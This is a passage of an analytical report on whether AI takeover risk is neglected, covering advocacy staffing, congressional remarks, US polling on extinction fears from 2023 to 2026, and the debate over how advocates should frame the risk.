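Segerie also thinks that the field employs too few people to deliver the message. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated that 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates worked on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The group relied largely on job titles, so a "policy analyst" who regularly briefs congressional staff would count as a researcher. It had also struggled to raise money, which gave it a reason to want funding moved towards advocacy.

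The ratio measures staffing, which is little guide to what people hear. An advocate may spend the year on chatbots and children rather than takeover, while a senator may quote a researcher's paper. Still, advocates are few by other measures. Segerie knows of fewer than five core AI safety organisations that devote any of their time to the UN. He also compares the about 45 non-technical organisations in AI safety with the 3,907 organisations that the UN's climate body has admitted as observers, though he acknowledges that the comparison is loose because the climate figure includes industry groups.

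Companies have far more access to policymakers than civil society groups or academics do. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cited by Segerie. Some of those companies' leaders have publicly warned about extinction. It is unknown whether their lobbyists did so in these meetings, but it seems unlikely that they led with it.

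His more unusual evidence is about what organisations leave out. He writes that almost all the think tanks whose staff talk freely to him about existential risk obscure it in public. CeSIA did this too, removing the page about risks when it redesigned its website, which made it look more institutional. During a campaign for "red lines", meaning international limits on what AI may do, he and his colleagues let the detailed explanation of the risks drop out of the FAQ. He now regards both as errors. Yet when a commenter urged him to restore the missing website material at once, he answered that it would happen at some point but was not a priority.

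He describes how about ten civil society organisations prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed the call for red lines, and in private they took catastrophic risk seriously. They wanted the submission to gain them access, and feared that senior officials would dismiss it before reading the rest if it named a risk the officials doubted. So they named no risk at all, "not even cyber", though they wrote repeatedly of a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks". They invited CeSIA to co-sign. Segerie hesitated for two weeks and pushed them to name the risks. CeSIA eventually declined and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

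He calls the other groups thoughtful people who made "a defensible bet about a specific audience". Even if the bet was a good one, an official who read the letter would have learnt that ten organisations wanted limits on AI, but not what they were afraid of. If many groups make the same choice, officials could reasonably conclude that few people are worried about takeover, which makes it more awkward for the next group to bring it up.

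It is hard to say how many groups make that choice, because Segerie doesn't name the organisations and sees only the part of the field that talks to him. The Center for AI Policy offers some support for his account. It kept its list of researchers and advocates private, partly because some groups that focus on catastrophic AI risk try hard to look like ordinary think tanks.

An omission may also be temporary or reflect a document's scope. When Bengio announced the first update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, the campaigner Connor Leahy complained of a "complete absence" of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. But the full 2026 report defines and discusses loss of control.

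### Congress and the news

Segerie himself supplies some of the best evidence that takeover is not neglected. He reports that by mid-2026, 40 current members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. In a later comment he gives the number as 39, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, so neither party dominates the discussion.

He adds that the number has doubled roughly every 5.5 months, but that cannot be true of the whole period. If five members had raised the subject in early 2023, that rate would give more than 700 by mid-2026, and Congress has only 535 members. Growing from five to 40 in about 40 months means doubling every 13 months. The faster rate may describe a more recent stretch. Forty members is about 7% of Congress, and Segerie counts only about three who push for safety even when doing so hurts their own interests.

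Politicians can also discuss AGI without considering that AI might take control, as the LessWrong post *What Washington says about AGI* shows. Its author had one AI model search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. Another model scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far China dominated their thinking. The author checked the quotations in the post but warns that the scores are noisy. The search found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members.

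The post lists 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously. It describes seven as mainly worried about losing a race to China. Senator Chris Murphy is more concerned with jobs and AI's spiritual effects, and Senator Mike Rounds with "bad guys" who might use AI to create pandemics. That leaves about a dozen members, or 2% of Congress, whose concern might include takeover, and the evidence for some of them is thin. Representative Dan Crenshaw, for example, is on the list largely because he recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023.

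Some of the dozen are very direct. Representative Brad Sherman predicted that people alive today will see new species more intelligent than humans, and said of the last time this happened, "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." A keyword search would miss this warning about takeover because it uses everyday words.

Other statements start like takeover warnings but turn to a different threat. At a June 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a clip from *The Matrix* as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (U.S. Congress, 2025). He then used the clip to warn about China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to "surveil and suppress us". He may well fear both outcomes, and he has said he is working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values.

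At the same hearing, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI "actor" that the world would have to contend with. Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of the committee's members. These remarks are signs of real attention, but the questions were more scattered when other members discussed AI at a House gathering in April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes questions about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, sexual deepfakes, AI systems that might refuse to take lethal military action, and energy use.

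The subject drew much more attention two months after Segerie's post. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. Common Dreams quoted another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people with knowledge of the talks said Coxon's resignation was a major reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bipartisan safety bill.

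Then, on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Gulf News ran the headline *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* above a line about rogue agents that could "seize the internet". Agents that held the internet would not yet have decisive control over humanity's future, but "take over" and "seize" are the language of takeover, and they came from the head of a leading AI company.

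It is unclear whether this interest lasted. Extinction had already been in the headlines in May 2023. Wilson thought it had largely faded from the news after that, but Karanam, a researcher at University College London, wrote in 2025 that headlines had been "full of" extinction warnings. Neither counted articles, and someone who reads mainly about technology could easily get a different impression of the coverage from someone who watches the evening news.

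### Neglected compared with what?

Whether takeover is neglected depends on how much attention it should get. Official texts give it less attention than other AI risks. G7 ministers gave several paragraphs to children's safety, a clause to chemical and biological misuse and nothing to loss of control. The gap is narrower in Congress, although about a third of the 21 members on the LessWrong list are mainly worried about China.

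A second way to judge neglect is to compare coverage with what experts worry about, and by that measure takeover can look adequately covered. Karanam and her colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted their free-text answers by hand into topics. Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for other misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. Karanam calls the results a "clear corrective" to media hype and points out that existential risk was not among the top ten concerns.

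That ranking depends heavily on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate topic, with 4.0% of answers, and one example was a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not be aligned with our interests. If the team had combined it with existential risk, the total could have reached 7.4%, putting it fourth, slightly ahead of jobs. The real total could be lower because some answers may have counted towards both topics, but even then this would be a minority concern that isn't especially obscure.

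The resulting figure of about 7% happens to match the share of UN submissions that raise loss of control, but this doesn't show that the submissions reflect expert opinion. The researchers were naming their greatest worry, while an organisation writing to the UN could mention as many as it liked. If 7% of experts put a risk first, presumably many more have it somewhere on their list, so submissions that reflected expert opinion would probably mention it more than 7% of the time. The choice of question also matters, because a researcher who gives catastrophe at least a 5% chance, as most did in the survey that Wilson cites, can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

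People who think takeover is neglected usually judge by a third measure, the probability of a harm multiplied by how bad it would be. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance of a takeover that kills all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, and a 10% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 50 million. The expected death toll is 82 million for the takeover and 5 million for the pandemic, so the takeover counts for about 16 times as much. But if the chance of takeover is one in 10,000, its expected toll falls to 820,000, and the pandemic counts for about six times as much. This comparison leaves out takeovers that kill nobody, whose badness depends on how much one values human control over the future.

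Of the UN submissions, between nine and 108 raised some version of loss of control, and 32 raised biorisk. Judging by the first set of numbers, even 108 submissions on loss of control is too few, while judging by the second, nine is about right and 108 is too many.

Serious people disagree widely about the risk of takeover. Segerie cites Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who puts it at about 45% if companies and governments carry on roughly as they are. Segerie thinks he and Ball, who prefers light regulation, disagree mainly because Ball thinks disaster is much less likely. Counting words in policy documents can't settle how likely disaster is. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figure would call takeover badly neglected even if every one of the 1,534 submissions had mentioned it in passing, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible could reasonably approve of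 what the G7 ministers chose to cover.

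## What do people believe about takeover, and how much does it matter to them?

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten humanity, though how many say so depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Few of them rank AI among their most important issues. Since 2023, the worry has grown mainly among liberals. Pollsters have mostly asked about extinction or harm from AI in general, and rarely about AI systems taking control without killing anyone, so the public's views on takeover itself have to be inferred from answers about related fears.

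### The polls of September and October 2026

In the three days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% saw a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

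*Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News poll released on 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. The second option is much closer to takeover, so the public's larger fear is misuse. But respondents had to choose one, and many of the 52% may fear autonomous agents too.

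Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in an October AP-NORC poll, 27% thought the pace of AI was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

The complaint about speed was already common before September. In February, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew's respondents could answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the two polls aren't strictly comparable. Still, there is little sign in these numbers that the September warnings changed many minds about the pace of AI.

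YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September, after the same week of warnings. The poll was about AI's impact in general, so it is little evidence of whether the British fear extinction or a takeover.

Americans are less settled on what should happen next. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. When Politico's pollster asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Support was higher in a poll published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), where just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a reason to read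 its numbers with care. In the same poll, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third of the sample must therefore have supported both positions, and a campaigner who quotes only the pause figure will overstate how many people have firmly decided to stop.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can distrust these leaders in general and still think they are honest about this risk.

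### How close do these questions come to takeover?

The best comparison between fear of extinction and fear of losing control comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,099 US adults from 31 March to 2 April. It found that 45% were very (18%) or somewhat (27%) concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the same survey, 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", including 57% who were very concerned. Of the 15 possible effects of AI that YouGov listed, only deepfakes made more people very concerned. Fewer people, 45%, were very concerned about the replacement of human jobs.

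The numbers are consistent with people fearing loss of control more than extinction, but a decline of oversight could also mean a hospital letting software set its staff rota or a bank letting it refuse loans. AP-NORC's question about keeping AI under human control is just as broad. Someone who answered yes to either question may never have imagined AI systems holding power that people cannot take back.

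Some people do have that picture, often from films. Commenting on the AP-NORC results, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that in *Terminator* "the robots came back and killed everybody" and that people relate to it. His main worry about AI, though, was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

Many people also doubt a premise of the takeover argument, that AI will outperform humans in more and more fields. In YouGov's spring survey, 54% thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Respondents were much more sceptical about particular jobs. Only 14% expected AI to be better than professionals at running a business in ten years' time, while 44% expected it to be worse. Even for creating software, which AI already does in large quantities at the leading companies, only 37% expected AI to be better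 by then. Someone who fears human extinction but doubts that AI will outperform professionals at running a business probably has only a vague idea of how the disaster would happen. They may never have heard an explanation, or may have heard one and not believed it.

### How wording moves the figure

Depending on the poll, a journalist could report that almost any share of Americans from 4% to 73% believes AI will kill everyone. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a result in the middle of this range. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adults picked up to three causes that they thought "the most likely to cause human extinction". 16% included "robots / artificial intelligence",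 while 55% included nuclear war, the most common choice. The lowest figure is from Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with ties to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI one of the gravest risks. It asked 2,444 adults to compare AI with four other specific threats, and 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

| What the pollster asked | Poll | Share |
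|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, early summer 2026 | 27% |
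| AI among the three most likely causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI the most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

These results could all be true, because someone with a single, unchanging belief can fit some rows and not others. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and a 6% chance each for nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. She is somewhat concerned, since 5% is frightening when everyone's life is at stake, and she may well call the risk moderate, so she belongs in the first three rows. She doesn't belong in the last three, because she doesn't think extinction is likely and she ranks AI fourth among the possible causes.

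The polls in the table are from different years, so some of the spread could be real change in opinion. But in April 2023, two pollsters asked about extinction from AI eleven days apart. On 3 April, 46% of YouGov's sample said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. On 14 April, Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Opinion can't have moved that far in eleven days, so nearly all of that gap must come from differences in the questions and methods.

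Asking people how likely extinction is, rather than how concerned they are, doesn't always produce a lower figure. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction without giving a deadline, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, close to the share who were concerned. But 62% said the same of an act of God, and 25% of an alien invasion. People can easily answer "somewhat likely" when they don't have to commit to a date or a number.

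Smaller wording differences also matter. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easier to accept than that it "will" end the human race. YouGov also recorded 18% as unsure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no opinion. Leaving out the unsure would raise YouGov's 45% to about 54%, closing about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac's 73%. The softer wording and September's news presumably explain much of the rest, but nobody asked both questions in the same week, so we don't know how much each contributed.

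People don't always answer consistently either. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, about four points lower than the share who were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The difference is small enough to be chance, but perhaps the word "AI" brings to mind a danger that "technology" does not.

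### Has worry grown since 2023?

YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race gives the longest run of comparable figures. In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), YouGov's poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November 2023, the figure was 43% in a YouGov sample of 1,989. A late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults found 36% with almost the same wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. By April 2026 the figure was back up to 45%.

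In the spring of 2026, three years after the extinction statement and a year after *AI 2027*, about as many Americans were worried as at the start. Concern was lowest in the period when Wilson thought existential risk had dropped out of the news. That is consistent with coverage driving concern, but one low reading is weak evidence for it.

Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot. That same month, nearly half of YouGov's sample said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Many people evidently agree that the prospect is worrying when a pollster brings it up, but seldom think about it otherwise.

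In June 2023 the same researchers tested the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Most people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among those who disagreed and explained why, the most common reason was that other problems, such as climate change, were more pressing. Others did not believe that AI would cause extinction. A speaker would need to answer these two groups differently. Better evidence that AI is dangerous might persuade the second group, but people in the first may already accept that there is some danger and still want governments to work on something else. The statement may have prompted the first objection by listing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, since people who read it as a ranking could easily think that AI did not belong there.

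People who say they know a lot about AI or use it often are more worried that it could cause human extinction, so ignorance of AI doesn't explain the worry. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% overall. In YouGov's survey of nine extinction causes, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Familiarity may make the danger more believable, or people who already take AI seriously may both use it more and fear it more.

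### Liberals and conservatives

The biggest change since 2023 is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Much of the gap seems to be recent. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In early June 2026, YouGov (2026) still found that similar shares of Democrats (71%) and Republicans (66%) thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The pollsters used different methods, but that probably doesn't fully explain why the gap grew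 from five points to about 25.

President Trump's position may be part of the reason. He played down the warnings in September and opposed a slowdown, and people often follow the leaders of their own party on unfamiliar subjects. Several incidents involving rogue AI agents were also in the news in the same weeks, and polls alone can't separate their effects from those of the warnings and the president's position.

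The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. Politico's pollster found that 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans described the risks of AI as "very serious". YouGov's question covered every kind of risk, and these figures count only the strongest answer, which could make the parties look further apart than they are if Republicans tend to be moderately worried.

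One result points the other way. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI from YouGov's list of extinction causes. But respondents could pick only three causes, and 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Democrats were also much more likely to pick a pandemic. The question measured concern about AI relative to other threats, and Democrats were concerned about more of those.

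The share among Trump voters is 60%, so a speaker can still raise the subject with either party. It is less clear whether the two parties' voters want the same thing done, since 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters backed a pause.

### Worried voters with other priorities

The Argument's poll is unusually useful because it measured both what people believed about AI risk and how much the issue mattered to them. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all the voters polled, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

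About 2% of voters both thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and called it a top issue. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, barely more than the rate of about one in 18 among everyone else. If this result holds up, a campaign could persuade millions of people that extinction is likely with almost no change in what they ask of politicians.

Voters who say extinction is likely may care more about grocery prices for several reasons. Some may not mean much by "likely", and the 17% who told Politico's pollster that destruction was "almost certain" surely include people expressing a general dislike of AI. Others may believe it but think it is far away, or that no politician could prevent it. Theusch said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

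Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see it in their own lives. Voters polled by The Argument opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. YouGov's spring survey also fits this explanation, since 61% expected AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expected the same for their own lives.

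None of this shows exactly where takeover would rank on an unprompted list of national problems. Only 6% of voters put AI in their top two, and some of them were presumably thinking of jobs, data centres or their children, so the share motivated by takeover must be smaller.

### Did AI matter in the 2026 midterms?

There is little sign that the warnings of September, which came after The Argument's poll, moved AI up voters' list of priorities before Americans voted on 3 November. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list. In an AP-NORC poll described in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), about eight in ten registered voters said lowering the cost of living should be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and about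 seven in ten said the same of ending the war.

The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), had similar results. About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). The remaining three in ten or so were split among all other issues, including healthcare and AI.

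AI did become an issue in the election through data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. Big majorities opposed having one built in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground. This opposition helped Democratic candidates, although most Republicans also objected to a data centre in their area.

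"A major factor" is much weaker than "the most important issue", because voters can call any number of things major factors when a pollster asks about each one. CBS says that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Opposing a data centre also doesn't tell us what someone thinks about takeover. A person may object to the noise, the electricity bill or the loss of farmland, and be happy for the company to build in the next county. But data centres, unlike takeover for most voters, are visible, nearby and something a local politician can block.

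Issues can also become more important to voters quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Ending *Roe* was already unpopular, but the polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. One of his colleagues at The Argument worries that the event that makes AI a priority for the public will be a crisis.

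## Should advocates name takeover or lead with more familiar harms?

Few of the Americans who worry about AI base their vote on it. People who fear a takeover disagree about whether to change that by naming takeover or by leading with harms to jobs, children or electricity bills. They also disagree about how listeners react to frightening claims, what honesty requires, and whether a law that people demand because of one risk will reduce another. Most of the dispute is about messages that mention extinction, so parts of it don't apply to warnings about a takeover that kills nobody.

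### Four arguments for plain speaking

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, Soares makes four arguments for the direct approach. The first is about honesty. If advocates fear superintelligence but talk about how much water data centres use, their argument will seem slightly off because they consider that issue secondary. Listeners will decide that the advocates are confused or hiding something, and will stop trusting them.

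This is a good argument against pretending, but the indirect approach doesn't require it. Suppose a lobbyist testifies for a bill to protect children from chatbots. She thinks the harm is real and the bill would help, though she took the job because she is afraid of a takeover. Everything in her testimony is true. If a senator asks why her organisation exists, she would mislead him by answering "to protect children". An honest answer would be that it worries mainly about humans losing control of AI and also supports this bill. So advocates can honestly lead with a lesser worry if they are willing to give the full answer when someone asks, and ideally they would publish it beforehand. A senator who finds takeover ridiculous may then discount what she says about children.

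Being open also serves advocates' own interests. Leicht, a critic of public campaigning on AI safety, writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior US officials already watch where the field's money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to its big donors. They could just as easily trace a campaign about harms to children if it had the same donors.

Soares argues that advocates don't need to substitute more familiar harms, because officials respond better when they hear the real concern, takeover. He describes a dinner at which people worried about AI brought up terrorists who might use it. An elected official replied that he feared something much worse: self-improving AI might lead to a superintelligence that wipes out humanity, and someone might build it within three years. The story shows that advocates sometimes underestimate their audience, but it involves only one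 official, and Soares mostly describes private conversations with people who had agreed to hear him out. He acknowledged in 2025 that members of Congress who praised the book in private were not yet willing to endorse it in public.

He may also have a different audience in mind from his opponents. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise large numbers of voters, who will give the subject a few seconds rather than a whole dinner. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, makes this distinction explicitly. It argues that extinction is the wrong opening for the public, but praises the campaign group ControlAI for using catastrophic risk to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

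The third argument is that policies to deal with deepfakes, or even with AI-assisted bioterrorism, are quite different from those that would stop companies building superintelligence. Soares grants that the issues overlap somewhat and that advocates can gain support by pointing out where. But he doubts that governments will "stumble into" an adequate response to a problem they aren't thinking about.

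Soares gave similar advice to friends who helped draft SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He wanted the bill to name extinction and to contain rules strong enough to address it. One of those friends took the veto as a sign that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He found this understandable, since people who expected extinction would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He accepts that the veto fits both explanations.

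His last argument is that time is short. The heads of AI companies were saying in 2025 that AI might outperform human AI researchers within one to four years, which would leave no time to lead people from familiar issues up to superintelligence. The indirect approach can be slow. Its supporters' favourite precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out of the death of the schoolgirl Molly Russell in 2017 and became law in 2023. A campaign that started in 2025 and took as long would finish in 2031. But a direct message is faster only if it persuades people, so this argument depends on Soares being right that they will listen.

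### Speaking as if the danger were obvious

Soares thinks much depends on the speaker's manner. If advocates sound ashamed of believing that AI might kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful, but they are more likely to take it seriously if advocates present it as a serious and widely shared concern. He suggests answering dismissive people by asking what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't.

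Other people who worry about AI agreed that confidence helps but objected to part of this advice. They said a speaker shouldn't act as though a belief is obvious when the audience doubts it, because this can seem condescending and doesn't address the listener's doubts. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty or talk down to people. He was criticizing advocates who focus so much on whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90% that they fail to convey that either would be outrageous.

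One of the critics suggested that speakers make a claim they are fully confident in, even if it is weaker than "everyone dies". For example, a speaker could say that companies are trying to build machines more capable than people without knowing how to control them. Listeners can check much of that claim against the companies' own statements. It is also closer to the idea of takeover, because it is about control rather than death.

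### Do people turn away from talk of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues list three barriers to direct warnings: people avoid thinking about death, they grasp exponential growth poorly, and the risk seems remote from daily life. They drew these barriers from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that people react this way to AI.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they play down or reject whatever reminded them. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a pause, they all rate an essay for or against their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

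This prediction has done badly in recent tests. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) could not reproduce a classic result from 1994 with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories, whether or not the original researchers helped to design the test. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported another set of failures. In the one large success, *Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife, 2025) found across 22 laboratories and 3,447 people that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. But that is only the first step of the theory, and it doesn't show that people then reject the message.

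Health campaigns are a closer comparison, because they use messages that try to frighten people into acting. According to *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, an article on the psychology of vaccination, the most comprehensive meta-analysis found that such messages work. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and the frightening version of its message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

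A frightening message may be more likely to backfire when people feel unable to do what it recommends. Someone scared of tetanus can book a vaccination, but there is nothing comparable to do about an AI takeover, and this may be a bigger obstacle than the mention of death. John Sherman, the video producer turned campaigner, told Transformer that the aim is less to convince people that superintelligence is bad than "that they can make a difference".

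The second barrier is better established but easier to overcome. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of Covid-19 cases on each of the previous few days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. In a second study, participants who received a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days judged the growth more accurately and were more supportive of social distancing. In a third, participants who worked out a forecast in steps of three days gave final estimates 173% higher than people who guessed in one go. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* likewise found that doubling times mislead people less than daily growth rates do.

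An advocate could use this technique by saying how often some measure of AI ability doubles. But people knew what a Covid case was and why more cases were bad, whereas a listener who accepts that AI is improving quickly may still not see why it would seize power. Exponential growth affects how soon a takeover could happen, but the basic argument for takeover risk doesn't depend on it, so this barrier is mainly a problem for warnings about urgency.

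On remoteness, Trippenbach and colleagues draw on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. But people can remember a danger without doing anything about it. They also address a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion even though no such war had happened. They attribute this to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and to millions of them remembering the Second World War. That is plausible, but it also suggests that a film can make an unprecedented disaster feel real if it resembles something people know.

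*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the research and found little support for climate campaigners' long-held assumption that remoteness is their problem too. People who see climate change as distant aren't necessarily less willing to act, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably lead to action.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) found similar results when it tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also seemed to reduce the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, perhaps partly because the message itself had taken up their time. A message that provoked negative emotions had the biggest effect in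 the study, increasing willingness to share information on social media by 12.1%, but it reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it. If AI is similar, a frightening video could spread widely while putting off the undecided people the campaign most needs.

The psychology therefore supports the indirect approach less strongly than its advocates suggest. Familiar harms may still move more people, and Trippenbach and colleagues' own message test, in which existential risk scored lowest, is separate evidence that they do.

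*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the public response to two campaigns. About 300 people came to a London protest in February 2026, the biggest yet held by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, and the residents were asking for something their local officials could grant. The protest may also not have been only about extinction. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) describes PauseAI marching through London that month with two other groups, Pull The Plug and Mad Youth Organise, and puts the crowd in the thousands. If this was the same event, it was a coalition march, and nobody can say how many people came because of extinction.

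### Ways of combining the two

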